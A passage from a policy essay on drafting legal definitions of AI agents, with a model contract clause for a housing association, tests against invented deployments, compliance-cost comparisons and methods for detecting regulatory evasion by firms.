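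Amazon's new terms for sellers define "Agent" to cover any automated software or AI system that accesses its services, according to Kessler (2026), who writes for an agency that advises sellers. On that reading, the term covers both an old script that updates prices and a language model that negotiates with suppliers, so a seller can't avoid the rules by claiming that its software is not AI. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* (2026) reports that Amazon announced the rules 15 days before they took effect and had introduced its own agents for sellers and advertisers a few months earlier. Under Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026*, anyone who kept using its selling services after that date accepted the new terms.

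Insurers use broad definitions of AI to avoid paying claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If an employee used a chatbot to polish a letter that contained bad advice, an insurer could try to apply such an exclusion even though the advice was the employee's own. A buyer's oversight clause and insurance exclusion should therefore not share a definition, because a broad one that increases supervision under the clause can remove the money for compensation under the exclusion.

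Public buyers have more power to set terms, but a narrow definition can leave products outside those terms. The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI excludes "any common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor, from its definition of an AI system. This made sense when the embedded AI corrected spelling, but an office suite may now include an agent that sends email, and its supplier could argue that the exclusion still applies. The EU's model clauses for public buyers come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others, so a supplier can avoid the stricter contract by persuading the buyer that its product is not high-risk.

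Bank terms often put the loss on the customer without mentioning AI. They commonly treat a payment as authorised if it comes from someone to whom the customer gave the login details. The American rule on electronic payments similarly does not protect customers against transfers by a person they gave access to, until they tell the bank that the person may no longer use the account. It is unsettled how this applies to software, which is not a "person". If banks succeed in arguing that the exception covers software, a customer whose agent pays the wrong builder cannot recover the money from the bank. The customer may not escape the purchase either, since E-SIGN keeps contracts made by an "electronic agent" valid. The customer could still try to claim under the contract with the agent's supplier, but that contract may well exclude liability too.

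### A model clause

The housing association could start with this text, which uses permissions and actions instead of the word "autonomous":

> 1. A "covered agent" is any software provided under this contract that can, with the access available to it, pay money, accept terms or send messages for the customer, or change or delete the customer's records.
> 2. The supplier must give the customer 30 days' written notice before giving a covered agent a new tool or permission, replacing its model, or letting it take an action that a person previously had to approve.
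> 3. The supplier must record every external action a covered agent takes, with the time, the account, the terms and the name of anyone who approved it. It must keep these records for two years and hand them over within five working days of a request. The customer may have the agent tested once a year and after any incident.
> 4. The supplier must ensure that anyone who provides a model, tool or sub-agent for a covered agent performs the same duties.
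> 5. If the parties disagree about whether software is a covered agent, either may refer the question to the expert named in Schedule 1, who must decide within 15 working days.
> 6. Until the expert decides, the software counts as a covered agent.

A supplier that wants to escape could attack each part, so the contract needs some further wording.

| Part | What the supplier might do | Words to add |
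|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition | Let the agent prepare payments and a separate "billing module" send them, or narrow the definition in online terms that staff accept later | "Software is a covered agent if it causes another program to take one of these actions. No other document between the parties can narrow this definition." |
| 2. Notice | Hide a new permission in a weekly list of 80 product updates | "A notice must go to the person named in Schedule 1 and state what the agent will newly be able to do. A new permission stays off until that person accepts it in writing." |
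| 3. Logs and audit | Call the records confidential, or lose them | "The supplier may show confidential records to an independent auditor instead of the customer, but may not withhold them. If a record is missing, the supplier bears any loss from the action unless it proves that the agent followed the customer's instructions." |
| 4. Subcontractors | Offer only "reasonable efforts", then report that the model's developer refused | "If a subcontractor refuses a duty, the supplier must perform that duty itself or tell the customer before signing that nobody will. The supplier is liable for a subcontractor's failures as if they were its own." |
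| 5. Expert | Object to the expert and send evidence late | "Schedule 1 names two substitutes. Nobody who has worked for either party in the past three years may act. The expert decides on the evidence received by the tenth working day and may assume that anything a party withheld would have hurt its case." |
| 6. Default | Suspend the service, or charge extra, until the customer gives in | "The supplier may not suspend the service or raise its price because of a dispute. It may switch off the disputed permission if the rest of the service continues." |

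The notice duty treats permissions and models differently because a supplier with 10,000 customers can leave a new permission off for those who have not accepted it, but can't run an old model for every customer who ignores an email. The customer gets 30 days to test a new model, and could also ask for the right to end the contract without a penalty if the agent's behaviour gets worse. Because Part 2 does not cover changes that the association's own staff make, the association should lock the settings so that only the person named in Schedule 1 can add a permission.

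Small suppliers can fairly object to part 4, because a company with twelve employees can't make a large model developer accept audits, and making the company liable for the developer's failures may only bankrupt it. But the supplier can record the agent's actions in its own software, since every payment has to pass through a tool that it connected. The duty to disclose gaps covers anything the supplier can't control, such as the developer's refusal to give notice of changes. This keeps the duties largely with whoever controls the agent's permissions, in line with the control test for split activity. The association should also check that the supplier's liability insurance has no AI exclusion, because a promise to pay for the agent's mistakes is worth little if the supplier has no money.

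Part 5 avoids two weaknesses of the earlier cases. The AGI panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, whereas here either side can start the process. Members of ISDA's committee come from firms that trade swaps and may gain from a ruling, so the model clause excludes anyone with recent ties to either party. The expert decides only whether the software has the access that part 1 describes. This mostly means checking account settings, so 15 working days should be enough.

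The default in part 6 matters because the agent keeps working during a dispute. An agent that makes 40 payments a day averaging €250 would pay out €150,000 over 15 working days. If the software did not count as covered during the dispute, all of that money could be paid out without any of the contract's controls. If it does count, the association could have someone spend three minutes checking each payment. That would take two hours a day, or 30 hours in total, and would cost far less than a serious mistake even if the checks proved unnecessary.

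A customer could abuse this default by calling every piece of software an agent to get free records and tests. The contract can discourage this by making the losing side pay the expert. If the expert finds that the software was never covered, the customer should also repay the supplier's documented extra costs.

Many customers won't get all six parts. A housing association with 300 flats has little influence over a global software company, which will offer only its standard terms. If the association can win only one concession, it should ask for new permissions to stay off until it accepts them. This is easy for the supplier, since it is usually a default setting, and it prevents the product from becoming more dangerous than the one the association chose without its knowledge. The association should ask next for access to the records, because it can't prove what went wrong without them.

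Tenants still have no rights under the clause unless the parties add some. A supplier will resist unlimited liability to thousands of people it has never met. A narrower promise would be easier to accept:

> Any tenant may obtain the records of what a covered agent did with that tenant's request, and may require a member of the association's staff to look at the request within one working day. Tenants may enforce this paragraph themselves, and the parties may not remove it without giving tenants three months' notice.

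The tenant who reported the gas leak could then get a person to read the report, though one working day is too slow for a gas leak. The association should keep emergencies away from the agent.

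## Testing a draft definition and revising it once in force

The supplier's lawyers will search the housing association's clause for gaps, and companies will do the same with any statute. A drafter can search first by listing some products, deciding which of them the duty should cover, applying the draft to each one and then looking for the easiest way to avoid the duty.

### Twelve invented deployments

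Suppose a legislature wants people to supervise software that can do serious harm to someone's money, records or access to a service. Its first attempt, the autonomy draft, covers any "system that autonomously plans and uses tools without human intervention". The twelve deployments below and all the workloads and wages in the example are invented.

Two people should separately mark which deployments the law ought to cover before either applies the draft definition, because its wording tends to influence their answers. If they disagree about several deployments, the law's purpose is unclear and better wording will not help.

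| Invented deployment | Should the law cover it? | Does the autonomy draft cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet macro that deletes duplicate rows from a shared customer list | No | No, it does not plan |
| Chatbot that answers questions about opening hours | No | No, it has no tools |
| Spam filter that moves email to a folder for 30 days | No | No, it does not plan |
| Payroll program that pays salaries set by staff | No | No, it does not plan |
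| Agent that books meeting rooms | No | Yes |
| Research agent that reads websites and writes summaries | No | Yes |
| Refunds agent that pays up to €200 at a time | Yes | Yes |
| Trading agent that buys foreign currency for a manufacturer | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agent that changes a live customer database | Yes | Yes |
| Invoice agent whose payments a clerk approves with a click | Yes | No, a human intervenes |
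| Loan program that scores applicants by a fixed procedure and sends refusals | Yes | No, it does not plan |
| Purchasing software in which one program plans and another places the orders | Yes | Arguably not, since neither program does both |

The autonomy draft classifies seven of the twelve deployments correctly. It omits three that can do serious harm and includes two that can do very little.

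### What escape costs

This count is too favourable because it leaves out how people would react to the law. The drafter should next take each deployment that the draft correctly covers and find the easiest change that would put it outside the definition.

For the refunds, trading and coding agents, that change is an approval screen and someone to click on it. If the screen costs €2,000, each click takes five seconds, and staff cost €30 an hour for refunds and €60 for trading and coding, the cost of escape depends on how often each agent acts. The refunds agent makes 300 payments a day, so clicking takes 25 minutes a day, or about 104 hours over 250 working days, and escape costs about €5,100 in the first year. Escape costs about €2,800 for the trading agent, which makes 40 trades a day, and about €2,400 for the coding agent, which makes 20 changes a day.

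To judge whether these escapes save a firm money, the drafter needs to know what compliance costs, and published estimates for the EU AI Act vary widely. The highest well-known estimate is in Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, which calculates that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that produced the underlying study, disputes this use of its numbers. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) suggests that Mueller simply added €330,000, the top estimate for setting up a new quality management system, to €71,400 for a year's upkeep. Such a system is a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. A firm pays the full amount only if it has no such system, and compliance costs less for its next product.

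Mueller defended counting the system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff replied that including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI already have one. Each side has a point, since the Commission's assumption fits a maker of medical devices better than a start-up with six employees.

The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* gives much lower figures for each application: €6,000 to €7,000 in one-time costs, €5,000 to €8,000 in recurrent costs, and €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. With one year of recurrent costs, the total is €14,000 to €22,500. According to DataGuidance, the CEPS study also estimated that compliance adds 17% to the cost of an AI system, or about €30,000 a year for an average product. CEPS stresses that the full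 17% applies only to a company that meets none of the requirements in its normal business.

All these figures are forecasts based on the 2021 proposal, and the high-risk duties they describe do not yet apply. The figures also cover all the Act's duties, so complying with a law that required only supervision should cost less. They are still good enough for a rough test. Almost any firm will be tempted to escape the duties if doing so costs less than €14,000, but very few will be if it costs more than €400,000.

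All three ways to escape the autonomy draft cost well under €14,000. Based on the cost comparison at the start, fining covered firms that fail to meet their duties would only make escape more attractive. Once firms have reacted, the draft would probably cover none of the six deployments it was meant for.

### Redrafting and recounting

A better draft can borrow from the definition of a "covered agent" developed earlier. Call this one the access draft:

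> This law covers software that can, with the access available to it, spend money, refuse someone a service, or change records that other people rely on, unless a person chose every important term of the action. Approving terms that software proposed does not count as choosing them. Programs that work on the same task count as one program.

Setting the old and new wording side by side helps when redrafting. Cavello and colleagues warn that changing a single phrase, such as "decisions" to "outputs", can alter how courts and regulators read a law. Here the new wording brings in all six intended deployments and drops the research agent, which can only read. But it also brings in the macro, the spam filter and the room-booking agent, because all three change records that people rely on, and wrongful inclusions rise from two to three.

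A firm can no longer escape the oversight duties by having someone click. To avoid them, it has to pay someone to make each decision, and so loses most of the labour the software saved.

| Deployment | Actions a day | Minutes to decide each one | Cost of deciding for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds agent | 300 | 3 | €112,500 |
| Trading agent | 40 | 10 | €100,000 |
| Coding agent | 20 | 30 | €150,000 |
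| Invoice agent | 200 | 3 | €75,000 |
| Loan program | 100 | 20 | €250,000 |
| Purchasing software | 50 | 6 | €37,500 |

(Trading and coding staff cost €60 an hour and everyone else €30.)

Every figure is above the Commission's range, so a firm with costs in that range would do better to comply. A firm facing costs of €400,000 would still prefer to fall outside the definition, but it would do so by having people make the decisions, which the legislature can accept. The legislature might also regret making compliance so expensive that firms stop using agents they could have supervised.

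The attack does reveal one cheap way to escape the definition. For perhaps €3,000, the shop could add a web form on which customers enter the amount they want back, the card to be credited and the date. It could then argue that "a person chose every important term", although its software still decides whether to pay. The remedy is to count only choices by "a person with authority over the money, service or records concerned", which excludes customers because they have no authority over the shop's money.

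The drafter can deal with the wrongful inclusions at the same time:

> This law does not cover software that can only change records, if the people affected can see each change and reverse it themselves for at least 30 days.

This excludes the spam filter and the room-booking agent from the definition. The coding agent is still covered because customers cannot see or reverse what it does to the database, and the macro is still covered because it deletes rows without leaving a trace.

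| Draft | Intended deployments covered, of six | Still covered after the attack | Wrongful inclusions, of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy draft | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Access draft | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Access draft with both repairs | 6 | 6 | 1 |

The table gives each kind of deployment the same weight, so one wrongful inclusion in twelve can be more serious than it looks. If a country has 50,000 such macros and each costs €14,000 to bring into compliance, the mistake costs €700 million. In practice, most owners would avoid that cost within minutes by switching on the spreadsheet's version history, which would take their macros outside the definition and make them safer. A drafter should still estimate how many deployments each row represents before accepting an error.

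A drafter who keeps adjusting a definition until it fits twelve examples may produce one that fits only those twelve. After the redraft, someone else should write a new set of cases, preferably based on real products, and the drafter should report those results separately.

### Drawing the line where substitutes are poor

The example succeeded by trial and error. In *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law* (1999), the tax scholar David Weisbach offers a more general way to tell which lines will hold. He points out that tax law often treats two similar things differently, such as a company's debt and its shares, with a continuous range of arrangements between them. Lawyers usually place the line by asking what "debt" or "corporation" really means. Weisbach thinks this fails because the words are least clear in the cases people fight over. He thinks legislators should instead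 ask what people will do to cross the line and how much they will waste doing it.

American law once decided whether a business owed corporate tax by looking at four features, including unlimited life. A business lacked that feature if a member's death or bankruptcy would dissolve it. Founders therefore wrote such a rule into their agreements, though the other members could agree to carry on regardless. Businesses paid lawyers to arrange this, and the government collected no corporate tax from them. New rules in the 1990s dropped the four features and relied mainly on whether the public can trade shares in the business. A company that needs the public's money cannot easily give up public trading. But Weisbach mentions signs that the change lost more revenue than expected, partly because companies set up entities that counted as corporations abroad and as partnerships in the United States.

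A definition should put a product on the same side of the line as its closest substitutes, so that anyone who wants to cross the line has to accept a noticeably different product. *An Efficiency Analysis of the Line Drawing in the Tax Law* (Weisbach, 2000) supports this with a formal model in which the benefit of keeping substitutes together often outweighs the harm of applying an inefficient tax to more things.

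There is a limit, because a burden can also drive people away from a product altogether. Economists approximate the loss from a tax, beyond the money it raises, as

loss ≈ ½ × elasticity × sales × (tax rate)²,

where elasticity is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. With sales of €1 million and an elasticity of 2, a 5% tax causes a loss of €2,500 and a 10% tax a loss of €10,000. Doubling the burden quadruples the loss. A compliance duty is worse than a tax in one respect, since the money goes on staff time and paperwork instead of to the government. This is a reason to keep duties light on products that customers would readily abandon, such as a free room-booking agent, even when they resemble something riskier.

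Applied to agents, the principle gives different answers for three features that a drafter might consider.

Payment authority is a good test for whether an agent falls under the definition, but only if requiring a person to approve each payment does not exempt it. An agent that waits for a click is nearly the same product as one that pays on its own, and switching to the click to escape the definition costs only €5,100. An agent that leaves every decision to staff is a very different product, with a cost difference of €112,500 a year. The law should therefore treat an agent that waits for a click the same as a fully automatic one.

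Write access works fairly well as a dividing line for companies but less well for individuals. A programmer working alone can copy an agent's suggested code into a file in seconds, so an agent that only suggests code is a close substitute for one that writes it. A company that makes thousands of changes a week cannot copy each one by hand. It could, however, let the agent write to a copy of its database and have an ordinary program merge the copy into the live version every night. This is almost identical to direct access, and the rule that programs working on the same task count as one ensures that both are treated the same way.

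The length of time an agent runs unsupervised is a poor threshold for a definition. As the eight-hour rule showed, a provider can avoid such a threshold by having the agent restart, which leaves it almost as useful to the customer as one that runs continuously. Avoiding a threshold based on spending or changes means lowering how much the agent can spend or change, which makes the product less useful.

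A safety regulator would need to adjust Weisbach's method before using it. Weisbach thinks many of the tax distinctions in the article serve no good purpose of their own, so they can be drawn wherever is most efficient. An oversight law is meant to prevent harm, so its drafter should start with features linked to that harm, then choose among them by considering what substitutes are available.

### Watching for escape after the law takes effect

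Some ways of escaping a definition appear only once companies have money at stake. If the law sets a numerical threshold, the regulator can look for bunching, where companies cluster just on the side that avoids the duties. Bunching is most likely where a small change in the number causes a large change in legal treatment. *Buenas Notches*, a review of such abrupt changes in tax policy, gives the example of Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, where earning slightly too much makes a person ineligible.

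The best evidence on firms comes from the American stock market, where many rules begin to apply when a company's public float, the value of the shares held by outside investors, passes a threshold. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) studied three rules with size-related exemptions. They compared the spread of company sizes under each rule with the spread in the years before it, as Columbia Business School explains, and found significant bunching below the thresholds. From the size of the bunching, they estimated how much firms would sacrifice to stay below. They put the total cost of disclosure and governance rules at 4.1% of market value for the median public company, and the cost of the cheapest of the three rules at 1.2%.

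These percentages depend on a model of what it costs a company to hold its float down, which nobody can observe directly, so they are less certain than the bunching itself. A lack of bunching also proves little, because firms may dislike a rule but be unable to control the number that triggers it. According to the study, these costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of American public companies, so too much of that fall should not be blamed on regulation.

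A regulator of agents could run a simple version of the test, often called a density test. Suppose heavier duties begin when an agent may spend more than €10,000 at a time, and a register records every deployment's limit. Before the law took effect, each €1,000 band between €7,000 and €13,000 contained about 100 deployments. A year later, the band just below €10,000 contains 190, and the two bands just above it contain 40 and 70. The 90 extra deployments below the threshold match the 90 missing above it. Chance usually changes the count in a band of 100 by about ten, so firms have almost certainly moved deployments below the threshold.

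Without figures from before the law, the regulator would have to estimate the normal number from bands further from the line. That is risky because people like round numbers and may always have set many limits at €10,000. It is better to start collecting the data a year before the duties begin.

Inspectors can use bunching to decide which firms to check, but it does not prove abuse. Some of the 90 firms may have cut their agents' limits and accepted slightly less useful software, which was the law's purpose. Others may now split a €15,000 order in two. An inspector can tell these firms apart by sampling their payment records.

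When a definition has no numerical thresholds, regulators need other signs of evasion, such as a sudden change of labels. If 120 of 500 suppliers stop using the word "agent" in the three months before the law takes effect, the regulator should check whether their products' permissions changed too. Yew and colleagues use the term "reverse AI washing" for wrapping AI in ordinary software so that it seems to fall outside the law. The term plays on "AI washing", which means exaggerating the use of AI to attract customers. A company that does both is easy to spot, because it advertises an agent that "handles everything" but describes a workflow tool in its legal filing. Labels also change with marketing fashions, so it would help to compare the same suppliers' websites in a country without the law.

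The most important signal for revision is harm caused by software that firms have classed as out of scope. Suppose firms have filed 30,000 exclusions and registered 2,000 covered deployments, and in one year the regulator learns of 60 serious incidents caused by excluded software and ten caused by covered software. Covered deployments have the higher incident rate, 0.5% against 0.2%, so the line between the two has some basis. But six in seven known incidents involve excluded software. If 40 of the 60 involve software that sends messages in customers' names, the regulator has found a gap in the access draft, which omits this action even though the earlier definition of a "covered agent" included it. The true number of incidents involving excluded software is probably higher, because firms outside the law usually have no duty to report. A short reporting duty for everyone who files an exclusion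 would fix this.

The EU has kept some of the information it needs for such checks. The Commission planned to stop registering systems that providers declare exempt, but the final law keeps the registration. According to Taylor Wessing, the EU's data protection bodies had objected that the plan would undermine accountability. However, CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), published by a law firm and promoted by Microsoft, explains that providers now have to publish only the condition they rely on, not their reasons. An authority can therefore count how many providers use each condition, but outside researchers cannot compare the providers' reasons.

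### Revising the definition

A law should set a date for its first review, because legislatures rarely revisit a definition unprompted. Two years after the duties begin is reasonable, since the regulator will then have two sets of annual data. The review should repeat the twelve-deployment test with new cases from the filings. It should also publish the deployments that the definition wrongly excluded or included, and the easiest ways around it that inspectors have seen.

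Different parts of a definition need different revision procedures. As in the hybrid form described earlier, the regulator can use a delegated power to change the list of covered actions and the numerical limits, but only the legislature can change the functional test. Yew and colleagues suggest that technical standards could help close some gaps in the AI Act, and that lawmakers could clarify that a system stays in scope when a firm adds a layer of human staff or ordinary software. Standards are quick to revise, but they cannot safely extend a definition beyond its wording, particularly in the United States.

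Transition rules for existing products can also let providers avoid oversight duties. Under the amended AI Act, if a provider has lawfully placed one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new deadline, it may keep supplying units of the same type and model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design stays the same. CMS describes this as "a strategically valuable opportunity". The rule makes sense for machines, which a factory builds in batches and eventually replaces. With software, a provider could sell one copy of a recruitment agent on 1 December 2027 and ten thousand copies over the following years. Whether those later copies stayed exempt would depend largely on whether a new model or permission counts as a change of design.

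Long notice creates another opening. In 1969 Congress gave the US Treasury the power to define the difference between debt and shares. According to Weisbach, the Treasury proposed rules eleven years later, finalised them quickly, then postponed and amended them repeatedly after criticism. Meanwhile bankers designed a security that counted as debt under the new rules, although no court would have called it debt before. The Treasury withdrew the rules before they ever took effect. Publishing a draft is still right, since it also lets honest firms and critics find mistakes. But the final text should be able to deal with arrangements that firms make in the meantime:

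> The regulator must review the list of covered actions two years after this law takes effect and every two years after that. It may change the list at other times only if software outside the list has caused serious harm. A change takes effect six months after publication. A deployment already in use on that date has a further six months to comply, but this period ends early if the deployment gains a new tool, permission or model. A deployment gets no extra time if its operator started or altered it after the regulator proposed the change and mainly to delay the duties.

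The grace period here belongs to each deployment and expires, so one early sale cannot shelter thousands of later ones.

### Whether revision destroys certainty

The strongest argument for leaving a definition alone is that companies plan around it. If it changed every year, each company would have to reclassify its software every year. If 10,000 deployments each need two hours of a specialist's time at €60 an hour, one revision costs €1.2 million, not counting any changes to products. Small firms suffer most because they hear of changes late, and some will avoid useful software to be safe. Frequent revision also favours firms that can afford to lobby at every review.

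The EU's experience shows that the timing of a change can matter as much as how often changes come. The main high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, but it appeared in the Official Journal only nine days before that date, on 24 July. Until shortly before it appeared, companies could not be sure whether to finish preparing or stop. Those that had prepared on time had spent money sixteen months early.

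Yet industry itself had asked for a postponement for the sake of certainty. In February, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) urged legislators to move the dates in a separate, faster law because companies lacked the standards and guidance they needed. The trade association had an interest in delay, but it was right that the standards were missing. A fixed text gives companies little certainty if they can't find out how to comply with it. Legislators could have avoided much of the trouble by starting the duties a set time after the standards were published, with a final date in case they never were.

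Knowing when the definition can change is a fair substitute for having one that never changes. A company can budget for a review every two years with at least six months' notice, but not for a court case that redefines its product or an emergency law after an accident. An outdated definition makes both the court case and the emergency law more likely. The exception for serious harm makes the timing less certain, so a regulator using it should have to publish the incidents it relies on and change only the item in the definition that allowed them.
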